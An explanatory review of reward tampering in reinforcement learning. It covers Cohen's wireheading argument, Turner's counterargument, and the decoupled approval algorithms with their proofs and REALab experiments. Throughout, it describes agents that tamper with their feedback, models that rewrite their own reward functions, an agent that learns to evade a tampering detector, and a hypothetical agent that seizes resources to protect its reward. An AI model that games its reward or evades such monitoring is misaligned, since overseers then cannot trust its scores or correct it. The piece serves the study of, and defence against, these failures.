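The first four lead to the experiment with the paper, after which the agent maximises what the camera records. The last two make this dangerous. However safe the camera already is, the agent can always use more energy to protect it from asteroids, equipment failures or people. Cohen's example is an agent raising its chance of lasting maximal reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Its goal gives it no reason to stop there and leave some energy for anyone else.

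In the CFMDP, the number on the box is the true feedback and the number the camera sees is the observed feedback. Putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera moves the world into a state where the corruption function makes the observed feedback differ from the true feedback. A standard learner's reward is its observed feedback, so in the experiment its reward must follow the number the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues thus arrive at the same objective that was derived for standard learners. But their agent reaches that objective by reasoning about its situation, so it doesn't need four billion attempts to find the counter by chance.

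Whether the test is worthwhile depends partly on how much the agent cares about later rewards. Suppose the agent gives up one unit of reward to run the test and, if the proximal model is right, can then earn 10 instead of 1 at each of the next n steps. If the agent gives that model a probability of 1%, the expected gain exceeds the loss once n reaches 12. At a probability of one in a billion, n has to exceed 100 million. Cohen and Hutter suggest in The Decoder that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans. Such a ban would remove the cases where the test is most attractive.

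Cohen thinks his third premise fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and people who could alter the score. He has also designed an agent for which the second premise fails, though he doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would lead to such an agent by accident.

His interviewers asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by covering the box during training and pressing a button to mark those readings as wrong. Cohen replied that the agent could keep the proximal model with a small change, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. He added that enough such complications might make the proximal model implausible to the agent, and that he would like people to investigate this.

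### The case that reward is not the target

In the same year, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. He focused mainly on policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, whose update rules use reward as a multiplier that strengthens whatever the policy just did. He therefore described reward as a tool that shapes an agent's decision-making, and saw no reason to assume that the trained agent would represent reward as a goal.

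He argues roughly as follows. When people use a reward button to train a robot to put rubbish in a bin, the early policy responds to things like rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those responses. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it already pursues tidy rooms. It can predict that pressing the button would retrain it to press buttons, which would leave the rooms untidy, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

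Turner also objects to two common arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on convergence theorems, but these assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that seek it, but training selects equally for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

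He makes an exception for AIXI, which he agrees would seize control of its reward because it is defined to maximise reward. He also accepts that if a robot hits the reward button by accident early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands the consequences of pressing it.

That second exception is equivalent to a misaligned update incentive. The agent in the two-action example tries x¹ freely from the start, so it ends up tampering even though it has no concept of reward. Turner's claim is about what an agent values and what it will do in new situations, which the two definitions don't cover. The derivation for standard learners is therefore compatible with his conclusion about a robot that never touched the button in training.

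### Where the two arguments collide

Turner and Cohen do disagree about advanced agents. Cohen replies to Turner that to succeed at a long series of unfamiliar video games, an agent must work out what brings reward in each one and then pursue it. If it does this, the rest of his argument applies, whether the agent values reward for its own sake or pursues it for some other reason.

Critics reply that an agent can work out where reward comes from without pursuing it. A monk may realise that a drug would feel better than any meditation and refuse it for that reason. A player who enjoys winning games would learn the rules of each new one quickly but would have no interest in editing the score. Cohen has conceded that he should have said more clearly that his first premise has the agent deliberately modelling where its reward comes from, but the monk does this too without seeking the reward.

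Cohen's argument is weakest in the step from modelling reward to pursuing it. The magic-box experiment is persuasive for an agent that selects its actions by predicted reward, as an explicit planner does, but someone has to show that a trained policy selects actions this way too. Success in training doesn't show this, because a policy that seeks reward and one that values the task itself behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the reward.

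The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the measure that shapes an agent from the states of the world that the agent tries to bring about. If training ends before release, the agent still pursues those states, but the measure no longer shapes it. If the agent keeps learning after release, the measure continues to shape it. Turner's advice about the button then has to hold for as long as the agent operates, because one accidental success with the button could begin to change what the agent pursues.

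Turner had argued that early in training an agent has no concept of reward for the updates to strengthen. By 2025 he had recognised that this doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

The evidence so far is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In new environments, some of the models rewrote their own reward functions, in fewer than 1% of cases. The review treats this as weak evidence that the danger is real, because nobody had trained the models to tamper and further training didn't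 eliminate the behavior. Turner treats the same low rate as support for his view, since the models could have tampered far more often. He has proposed a stricter test, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between finishing the task and getting more reward without finishing it. He predicts that standard training will not produce a system that interferes with its reward signal and chooses the reward more than 70% of the time.

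## Decoupled approval as a way to remove the incentive

A myopic learner still jams its counter whenever its work takes it past it, because the score for an action reaches the learner only after the action has had a chance to distort the score. The simplest remedy is to collect the score before the action is taken.

### Scoring an action before it happens

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Instead of pursuing an outcome, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long reflection, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer only has to judge the next action, which is easier than defining a goal that stays right in every future situation. He expected mistakes to do less harm in this design. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, but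 it doesn't pursue a wrong goal with all its ability.

Uesato and colleagues build on this idea. To explain their method, they first describe an algorithm called Human-in-the-loop Approval, which works as follows:

1. The agent sends its supervisor a text description of the action it proposes.
2. The supervisor scores the proposal.
3. The agent carries out the action. (The designer can also have it do nothing if the score is too low.)
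4. The agent learns from the score.

The supervisor gives the score before the agent acts, so an action cannot corrupt its own score. If the can-collecting robot proposes to shake its bin, the proposal receives a 0 while the bin is still steady. If an earlier shake has left the bin rattling, the channel adds the same amount to the score of every proposal and favours none of them.

The learner also has to be myopic. Shaking the bin would inflate the score of the robot's next proposal, so a learner with a discount factor above zero would have an incentive to shake it.

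Uesato and colleagues call this algorithm impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person before every step. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on supervising autonomous systems, raises the same difficulty and suggests consulting a person on a small random share of decisions, such as 1 in 100,000. The system acts on a prediction of the person's answer in every case, so the actual answer can arrive long after the decision.

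Decoupled approval also allows late answers and needs no predictor. But the agent may have corrupted the feedback channel by the time a late answer passes through it, so the algorithm has to ensure that this corruption doesn't favour the action that caused it.

### Drawing the action and the query separately

At each step, a decoupled approval agent draws twice from its policy, once for the action it takes and once for the query it sends to the supervisor. The two draws are independent, like two throws of the same loaded die. Uesato and colleagues call their policy-gradient version DA-PG. It repeats these steps:

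1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from π(· | s, θ) and take it.
3. Draw a query k from the same distribution, independently of a.
4. Receive the next state s′ and the observed feedback d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
5. Update θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s, θ).

The last step updates the policy using the feedback on the query. The action determines the agent's next state, and therefore whether the channel is corrupt, but the update does not credit the action for the feedback. If the designer set k = a, the algorithm would be an ordinary policy-gradient method that learns from approval with γ = 0.

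Consider again the CFMDP with two actions, where the true approval is 1 for x⁰ and 0 for x¹, and landing in state x¹ adds 10 to the feedback. Suppose the agent takes x¹ with probability p. The channel then adds 10p on average, whichever action the agent asks about. The expected readings are

- 1 + 10p for a query about x⁰, and
- 10p for a query about x¹.

The right action scores 1 higher at every value of p. An ordinary learner, which requests feedback only on the action it takes, receives 1 for x⁰ and 10 for x¹.

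The action taken and the action queried are drawn independently, so they often coincide. If p is 0.95, they are the same on about 90% of steps. Requiring the agent to query an action it isn't taking would make the query depend on the action taken, which can teach the agent the wrong preference. Suppose the extra 10 came from landing in state x⁰ instead. The agent would query x¹ only when it had taken x⁰, and receive 10, and would query x⁰ only when it had taken x¹, and receive 1. It would therefore learn to prefer x¹, although x⁰ is the better action and an ordinary learner would have found it.

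In Everitt and colleagues' decoupled learning, the agent receives readings about randomly chosen states. Decoupled approval keeps the query in the agent's current state, so the supervisor spends her time on situations the agent gets into. But the agent can't check a reading against one taken from another state, so it never finds out which readings are false and relies on the corruption affecting all queries equally.

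### Why the corruption cancels

Proposition 7 in Uesato and colleagues states that, under additive query-independent corruption, the expected DA-PG update equals the expected update of an ordinary approval learner with a perfect channel. This holds in every state and for every policy. The proof starts from the expected update, leaving out the step size:

E[c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) ∇ log π(k | s)]

The assumption about corruption lets us replace the observed feedback with the true feedback plus an amount that depends only on the next state:

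= E[(δ(s, k) + cₛ′) ∇ log π(k | s)]

Next, the expression splits into two parts. The next state s′ depends on the action a, while the gradient depends on the query k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the average of the product of corruption and gradient is the product of their averages:

= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[cₛ′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is the sum of the gradients of the probabilities, which is zero. This leaves

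= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)]

With a perfect channel, an ordinary learner's action has the same distribution as k, so this is its expected update.

The proof fails for an ordinary learner with a corrupt channel at the step that splits the expression. The learner's query is its action, which influences the next state, so the corruption and the gradient are not independent.

The numbers from the earlier example agree with the proof. If the two actions start with equal preferences and the step size is 0.1, the four combinations of action and query are equally likely:

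| Action taken | Query | Observed feedback | Change in preference for x⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | x⁰ | 1 | +0.05 |
| x⁰ | x¹ | 0 | 0 |
| x¹ | x⁰ | 11 | +0.55 |
| x¹ | x¹ | 10 | −0.50 |

The average change is +0.025, exactly what a perfect channel would give. The ordinary learner's average change was −0.225.

Decoupling removes the incentive to tamper, but large corruptions still slow learning because they make single updates much noisier. In this example, the standard deviation of an update is about 0.37, compared with 0.025 without corruption, so the agent would need over 200 times as many steps to estimate the direction equally well. Subtracting the average reading for the state, as practitioners usually do, removes only about a third of this standard deviation, because the 10 appears on some steps and not others.

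Uesato and colleagues use the proposition to prove aligned update incentives for a simple kind of policy, a mixture of two fixed policies, π₁ and π₂, whose proportions depend on a single number z. The expected DA-PG update to z is a positive number times the difference in expected approval between π₁ and π₂, so it always shifts the mixture towards the policy with higher expected approval. Expected approval rises steadily with that policy's share, so no step can overshoot.

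A neural network has no such guarantee. Under standard conditions the expected gradient converges to zero, but learning may stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies. Uesato and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy only when expected approval is a concave function of the policy's parameters, so that any local maximum is also a global one.

The proof does not require the supervisor to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such a supervisor "tampering-agnostic" and consider this an important advantage because it is hard to foresee every form of tampering. A penalty for detected tampering stops working once the agent finds a form that the detector misses.

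The drawback of decoupled approval is that it gives the agent no incentive to avoid tampering either. If two routes to the cans are equally good but one knocks the counter, a supervisor who doesn't take tampering into account gives both the same score, so the algorithm does not favor either route.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes decoupling in causal terms. It classes the reward mechanism as a "delicate" part of the state, which the agent should have no incentive to control. On this reading, decoupled approval evaluates each action as if another action, sampled from the agent's policy, had determined the mechanism's condition.

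### The Q-learning version and a hidden correlation

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, keeps an estimate Q(s, k) for each action the agent can ask about. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and mostly asks about it too, but it draws the two separately. After each query it moves one estimate towards the reading:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

With an ordinary step size, this rule usually leads to tampering in the two-action example, even though the draws are independent at every step. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to confounding, which occurs when a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. Here the common cause is the policy, which changes during training. When it favours x¹, the agent often takes x¹ and often asks about it, so most queries about x¹ come when all readings are high.

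This effect can be strong. For example, suppose the agent takes and asks about x¹ 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second half.

| | Average reading for x⁰ | Average reading for x¹ |
|---|---|---|
| First half (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 |
| Second half (p = 0.1) | 2 | 1 |
| All queries together | 2.8 | 8.2 |

In each half, x⁰ leads by 1. But 90% of the queries about x¹ fall in the first half, compared with 10% of the queries about x⁰, so over all of training x¹ appears much better.

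In the runs by Uesato and colleagues, the estimate for x⁰ repeatedly rose and then dropped. While x¹ had the higher estimate, the agent kept the channel corrupt, and its occasional queries about x⁰ usually returned 11. These answers raised the estimate for x⁰ until it exceeded the one for x¹. The agent then switched to taking and asking about x⁰ and received 1 as feedback, and the estimate for x⁰ fell sharply, back below the one for x¹. Over the runs, x¹ had the higher estimate on almost all steps.

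The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the step size by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M(s) × π(k | s))

Here α₀ is a small constant and M(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, which makes the steps shrink over time. The estimate moves further when the agent asks a rare question. In the example with two halves, this gives both halves equal weight, so the averages are 6 for x⁰ and 5 for x¹.

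The correction works because the probability of asking about k, multiplied by the step size for k, is now α₀/M(s) for every query. The expected change in an estimate is therefore

(α₀/M(s)) × [δ(s, k) + E(cₛ′) − Q(s, k)]

The expected corruption E(cₛ′) is the same for every query. It disappears when one subtracts the expected change for one action from that for another:

(α₀/M(s)) × [(δ(s, k₁) − δ(s, k₂)) − (Q(s, k₁) − Q(s, k₂))]

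So the gap between two estimates moves, on average, towards the gap between the true approvals (Proposition 9). In the limit, the two gaps become equal with probability 1 (Proposition 10). The proof adapts the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but the agent needs only their order, which is correct.

DA-QL also makes it safer to learn about bad actions. The share of random actions shrinks with each visit to a state, while the share of random queries never falls below a fixed minimum. The agent can therefore keep asking for feedback on an action it has almost stopped taking, whereas an ordinary learner has to take an action to get feedback on it.

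In the 100-run test by Uesato and colleagues, where the ordinary learners always failed, both decoupled algorithms nearly always succeeded.

| Algorithm | Runs that favoured x⁰ on over 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning from approval, not decoupled | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Policy gradient from approval, not decoupled | 0% |

In the remaining 2% of DA-QL runs, the agent still favoured x⁰ more than half the time. In some DA-PG runs, the agent began with such a strong preference for x¹ that it never explored enough to lose it.

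Without the correction, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. When the estimates started at 0 for x⁰ and −1 for x¹, the uncorrected algorithm frequently learned the right behaviour, while ordinary Q-learning learned to tamper right away. An ordinary learner reads 10 every time it tries x¹, but a decoupled learner gets that reading for x¹ only when it happens to take x¹ and ask for feedback on it in the same step, which is rare if it seldom chooses x¹.

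These runs are mainly a check on the theory, because the example satisfies the assumption about corruption by construction.

### Corruption that treats queries differently

Uesato and colleagues believe that additive, query-independent corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Some kinds of violation matter more than others, as two changes to the two-action example show. The calculations for these variants are not from their paper.

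In one variant, landing in state x¹ makes the channel return 10 regardless of the true feedback. In the other, landing there adds 10 only if the query was about x¹, which makes x¹ a self-aggrandizing action.

| Effect of landing in state x¹ | Expected reading for x⁰ | Expected reading for x¹ | Lead of x⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every reading | 1 + 10p | 10p | 1 |
| Replaces every reading with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | 1 − p |
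| Adds 10 to queries about x¹ only | 1 | 10p | 1 − 10p |

Replacing the readings violates the assumption but leaves the incentive intact, because the replaced readings contain no information about either action and the remaining ones still favour x⁰. The lead of x⁰ shrinks as tampering becomes more common, so an agent that starts out tampering 99% of the time has a lead of only 0.01 to learn from. If the replacement is permanent, as when an assistant installs a rating form that always returns 10, the agent learns nothing more. It has no incentive to install the form but could still do so by accident.

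The self-aggrandizing action is more dangerous. Once p exceeds 0.1, x¹ has the higher expected reading, and each update tends to make the agent choose it more often. Below 0.1, the updates tend to reduce p. An ordinary learner reads 1 and 10 at every value of p, so decoupling still helps, but only if the agent rarely tampers at the start. An agent that starts by choosing between the two actions at random has p = 0.5, so it will learn to tamper.

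If tampering adds L to the approval returned for queries about the tampering action, and the right action's true approval is higher by G, then tampering gets more approval on average once its probability exceeds G/L. This threshold falls as the corruption grows. For G = 1 and L = 1,000, the agent is safe only while it tampers on less than one step in a thousand.

Uesato and colleagues conjecture that, under weaker assumptions, updates may still be guaranteed to stay aligned with high probability as long as the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose a self-aggrandizing action at each step. They suspect this is why decoupled approval can work in simulations where the original assumption fails, but they leave the proof to future work.

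The variant with the self-aggrandizing action supports the conjecture and also shows how much a proof would have to rule out. "Sufficiently unlikely" means less than G/L, so a designer would need to know roughly how large the corruption could be. Chance can also push an agent over this threshold. Suppose a DA-PG agent has p = 0.05, which is below the threshold, and a step size of 0.1. On one step in 400, it both takes x¹ and asks about it, and reads 10. That single update raises p to about 0.26, well above the threshold. With a step size of 0.01, the same coincidence raises p only to about 0.06, so the protection depends partly on small steps.

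The calculation also assumes that the corruption ends when the agent goes back to x⁰. Suppose instead that an assistant persuades its user that flattery is good advice, and that he stays persuaded. Every later query about flattery then gets an inflated score, whatever the assistant is doing at the time. Keeping p low no longer protects against this, because one success affects all those later scores.

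### Approving actions that nobody carried out

Decoupling cancels what the channel adds to the supervisor's answer, but it doesn't correct her own mistakes. If she wrongly gives x¹ a score of 2, the algorithm will settle on x¹ as reliably as it would otherwise have settled on x⁰. Uesato and colleagues' guarantees therefore hold only if her approval is accurate.

Decoupling makes accurate scoring harder. A supervisor can watch what follows from an action the agent has taken, but if the agent turns left into the kitchen and asks her to score turning right towards the stairs, she has to imagine what would have happened. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which their experiments avoid by using a simulated supervisor.

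The same restriction provides part of the protection. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes between judging the individual steps of a piece of work and judging its result. It describes the decoupling algorithms as a particularly pure form of judging steps, because they prevent feedback from depending directly on outcomes. An assistant may still influence what its user will like later, but doing so doesn't raise the score of the action responsible. The drawback is that an action that works for reasons the supervisor didn't foresee doesn't get a higher score for having worked.

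Christiano accepted a limit of this kind for approval-directed agents, which take an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. A chess program that follows its overseer's approval plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped designers would improve the overseer and the agent together, with help from earlier agents.

Uesato and colleagues mention two proposals along these lines, both from work involving Christiano. In amplification, the learned agent helps the supervisor evaluate actions. In debate, the task is structured to make the supervisor's job as easy as possible.

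The amount of approval needed is another drawback. The agents in their 3D simulations trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person scoring one query per second would need more than three years of nonstop work to provide that much feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite two other approval-based algorithms that learned Atari Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback, partly by also learning from unscored experience. Neither used decoupled queries, so these results don't show how much feedback a decoupled agent would need.

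An advantage of approval over demonstrations is that the supervisor can show how much a choice matters, whereas simple imitation treats every departure from the demonstrator as equally serious. If she gives every action nearly the same score when the choice is unimportant, and very different scores when it is critical, the algorithm concentrates on the critical choices.

To use this advantage well, she has to decide what to assume about the agent's later behaviour. Suppose the can-collecting robot is far from its charger and its battery is running down. Searching once more may be the best action if the robot will turn back in time, but a bad one if it hasn't learned to. The simulated supervisor assumed the best possible later behaviour. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect what the current agent will do, but the scores would then have to change throughout training,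 which a person may find unnatural.

Later work treats how to construct approval as a separate problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) sets up a comparison between exact approval and noisy, misspecified and learned versions. *MONA* (2025), which it extends, suggests that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent then does. An overseer who approves only plans she could complete herself would be safer but too restrictive. An overseer with a perfect simulator of the results would create incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

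## Experiments with feedback stored in movable objects

The guarantees for decoupled approval assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query. A real agent would corrupt its feedback physically, such as by bumping into a machine, and the result need not follow this simple rule. Uesato and colleagues therefore also tested their algorithms in REALab, a simulation platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2020. It runs on an internal simulator that uses the Unity game engine.

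Unlike most simulators, REALab has no reward channel. All feedback travels through objects in the simulated room, and the agent can push, carry or throw them.

### Registers, meters and feedback providers

A register is an object that stores a number as one of its physical properties. The experiments used two-block registers, which store the number as the distance between a base block and an offset block.

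If the agent moves the offset block, it corrupts only the next reading, because each new piece of feedback puts that block back in its proper place. Nothing puts the base block back, so moving it corrupts every reading from then on.

Suppose the blocks lie on a line, and a reward of 1 places the offset block one unit beyond the base block's usual position. During the first step, the agent pushes one of the blocks, widening the gap by 30 units.

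| Step | Feedback written | Reading if the agent pushed the offset block | Reading if it pushed the base block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 31 |

In this idealised case, moving the base block adds 30 to every later score, which fits the assumption behind decoupled approval. Collisions in the simulator are less regular, and a thrown offset block may land somewhere that has little to do with the number just written. Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption doesn't hold in REALab, so the experiments there test decoupled approval outside the conditions of its proofs.

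REALab also has meters and feedback providers. A meter measures something in the simulated world, like the counter in the can-collecting robot's bin. A feedback provider acts as the supervisor, determining the feedback and writing it to the feedback register. In these experiments, the provider was a program that computed the designer's feedback function.

The decoupled agents also send their queries through a register. An agent that disturbed this register could receive a score for an action it did not query. The CFMDP does not model this kind of error.

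### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls a character from a first-person view and has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 sits behind a locked door, which opens when the character stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

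The non-embedded agent, the baseline for accidental tampering, learned from true rewards sent directly to it. The Standard RL agent received the same rewards through a register. Both agents used R2D2, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network with memory.

The other agents learned myopically from approval, which also reached them through a register. Approval QL (Q-learning) and Approval PG (policy gradient) queried approval for the action they were taking. Their decoupled versions, DA-QL and DA-PG, sampled the action to take and the action to query separately, but were otherwise the same.

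The approval came from the non-embedded agent's neural network, not from a human supervisor. The researchers had trained this network in advance on the true rewards, and its approval included no explicit penalty for tampering.

Most agents trained for 8 hours, but the Standard RL agent trained for 24. The researchers then froze each agent and averaged its results over 5,000 episodes. An episode counted as tampering if true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The reported figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds.

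| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | true reward, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard RL | reward through a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval QL | approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without its correction | approval of a separate query | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
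| DA-PG | approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |

Standard RL did little of the task. Its true return was 1.0, equivalent to one small apple per episode, while its observed returns were roughly 300 times those in the non-embedded setup.

The undecoupled approval agents tampered when their route took them past a register. In one recording, the agent gathers apples until it reaches a register, throws the register, and then goes back to the apples. The myopic robot in the corridor example behaved the same way.

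Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, the tampering rate fell from 78% to 26% with myopic approval, then to 12% with decoupling. Uesato and colleagues credit the first drop to myopia, but the myopic agent also learns from approval instead of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of myopia. Comparing each approval agent with its decoupled version is cleaner, because only the choice of query changes, apart from the step-size correction in DA-QL.

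### How much of the difference is noise

Two seeds are few for deep reinforcement learning, where results can vary a lot between runs. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds and mean returns by less than 1. The exception was standard RL, whose tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds. They suspect that its enormous observed returns made training unstable.

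By these figures, decoupling reduced the tampering rate by 14 percentage points for Q-learning and 12 for policy gradients, several times the reported variation. The return also rose by 2.4 for Q-learning, but by only 0.3 for policy gradients, which is well within seed variation. In this task, therefore, only the Q-learning results support the claim that decoupling also improves task performance.

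DA-QL still tampered twice as often as the non-embedded agent. Rohin Shah suggests in his Alignment Newsletter that this could be noise. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the step-size correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table. Chance in the evaluation can't explain the gap of 6 percentage points, since the standard error of a 12% rate over 5,000 episodes is only about half a point. Chance in training could explain it, but the gap is at least twice the reported variation between seeds. Noise therefore seems the less likely explanation, although two runs are too few to rule it out.

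### Penalising detected tampering

Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing tampering directly. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering, subtracted a penalty from the Standard RL agent's reward whenever the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the network's confidence was high enough.

The detector seemed to work well at first. In a test on a Standard RL agent it had not seen before, it detected every episode with tampering. Adding it to the non-embedded agent reduced that agent's tampering rate from 6% to 2%, with hardly any loss of return.

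The Standard RL agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to get around it. It tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a true return of 1.2. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff. The penalty failed to prevent tampering, but Standard RL's results varied too much between seeds to conclude from the 84% rate that the detector made tampering worse.

Testing the detector on an earlier agent did not reveal this, because that agent had no reason to evade it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could use a detector to decide whether to release a system, instead of training the system against it. They also think a penalty could work alongside an algorithm such as decoupled approval, which at least doesn't reward tampering that the detector misses.

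### When the approver itself discourages tampering

In a second 3D task, Seek-Avoid, the agent must collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The researchers trained the approver for this task with a tampering penalty, which they computed by comparing the true and observed rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | 1% | 14.1 |
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
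| Approval PG | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |
| Approval QL | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| DA-QL without its correction | 1% | 11.6 |

Decoupling did not reduce tampering in this task, since the undecoupled approval agents already tampered in only 1% of episodes. DA-QL earned a higher return than Approval QL, but Approval QL's return in this task was the only one that varied by more than 1 between seeds. With policy gradients, the undecoupled agent did slightly better.

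Uesato and colleagues attribute the low tampering rates to the approver. They observed that approvers without the penalty tampered often in Seek-Avoid, and so did agents trained on their approval. This limits one of the main advantages they claim for decoupled approval, which is that the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering.

The penalty also required access to both the true and the observed reward. An experimenter has both in a simulation, but a real supervisor would need an independent way to check whether the channel was still working.

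### A thousand random problems

The 3D tasks take a lot of computation to run, so they can cover only a few situations. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small CFMDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions, and random rewards and transition probabilities. They gave each state a random amount of additive corruption, scaled up to exceed the rewards. A Q-learning agent trained without corruption supplied the approval.

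An agent succeeded if its true return was more than 80% of the approver's. DA-PG succeeded in 100% of the problems and Approval PG in 35%. On average, Approval PG received higher observed approval than DA-PG but lower true approval.

Approval PG's successes are unsurprising. When transitions are random, the right action may lead to corrupted states about as often as the wrong one, or more often. In either case, the corruption does no harm.

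These problems are built to satisfy the assumption about corruption, so DA-PG's perfect score mainly confirms that the theory works beyond the two-action example. Only Unlock Door provides evidence that decoupling helps when the assumption fails.

### Where the registers stood

Kumar and colleagues had to place the registers near the apples before agents discovered tampering.

The 78% tampering rate of Standard RL therefore measures how often an agent tampers once it has found out that it can, not how often an ordinary agent would tamper in a typical environment. If the registers had been at the far end of a long corridor, the same training might have produced an agent that never tampered but had the same incentive to do so.

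The placement of the registers also affects how useful decoupling appears, so the gap of 12 to 14 points between decoupled and undecoupled approval agents is specific to this room. Undecoupled agents tamper only when they encounter a register on their way. Moving the registers off the usual route should therefore remove most of the gap, and putting them in the middle of the route would probably widen it.

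### Easy conditions for recovery and approval

Each episode starts with the registers back in working order. Shah points out that many real cases have no such reset. If an agent rewrites the program that computes its reward, even once while exploring, the damage may be permanent. Decoupled approval wouldn't reinforce the action, but that wouldn't undo the damage. He thinks decoupling is more likely to be enough when each act of tampering does little harm and only many together would be serious. He also expects it to help more with future systems that reason about an action before trying it, since removing the incentive might stop them from ever tampering.

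The simulated approver also made learning easier. Its network had already learned the task from secure rewards and could instantly score any action, including actions that nobody carried out, so the agents mostly had to recover its strategy. DA-PG came close, with a return of 13.7 against 14.8, while DA-QL's return was about a fifth lower than the non-embedded agent's. The experiment fairly tests whether corrupted scores mislead the agent, but provides no evidence that people could supply scores of that quality.

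### REALab as a unit test

Programmers use unit tests to check that one part of a program works. Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a "valid but incomplete unit test" for tampering. This seems to mean that a learning algorithm that fails in REALab has a real problem, but one that passes may still tamper elsewhere.

The results strongly support calling the test "incomplete". Approval QL looks safe in Seek-Avoid, where it tampered in 1% of episodes, but it tampered in 26% in Unlock Door. An algorithm can also pass because its registers were out of reach, or because its designer forbade the agent to touch blocks, a rule that would not protect a human supervisor from manipulation.

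Whether the test is valid depends on what counts as failing it. A tampering rate far above the baseline is good evidence that an agent has an incentive to tamper, which theory predicts for Standard RL. A low return is much weaker evidence of that incentive, as the imitation agents show.

Uesato and colleagues trained two agents to copy a demonstrator. One learned only from situations the demonstrator got into. The other used DAgger, a method in which the learner chooses most of the actions during training, so it also sees demonstrations for situations its own actions lead to. With secure demonstrations, each agent earned a return of 14.0 and tampered in 8% of episodes. When the demonstrations came through a register, the DAgger agent's return fell by roughly half and the other agent's by roughly three quarters.

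The researchers attribute most of this loss to the design of the register. Random actions often moved the blocks so that every reading was off by a constant amount for the rest of the episode. This shift only adds noise to approval feedback, but it turns a demonstration sent as an integer into a different action. Imitation might have scored much better with a different encoding. A poor score in REALab can therefore reflect a bad match between the feedback and the channel that carries it, and isn't by itself evidence of a tampering incentive.

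### Availability and later tests

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues call REALab "our internal platform" in the post announcing their work. DeepMind doesn't appear to have released it, and no independent reproduction of the 3D results seems to exist. The researchers published videos of their agents and pseudocode for both decoupled algorithms. Readers can rerun the two-action example from its description, but they can't check the tampering rates in Unlock Door from the videos alone.

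*MONA*, also from DeepMind, tests myopic approval in a later and much simpler experiment called Camera Dropbox. A camera monitors an agent that moves boxes in a small grid world. The agent is meant to score once, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reproduced the setup on a 4-by-4 grid with a limit of 50 steps. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases, and the agent trained with myopic approval never did.

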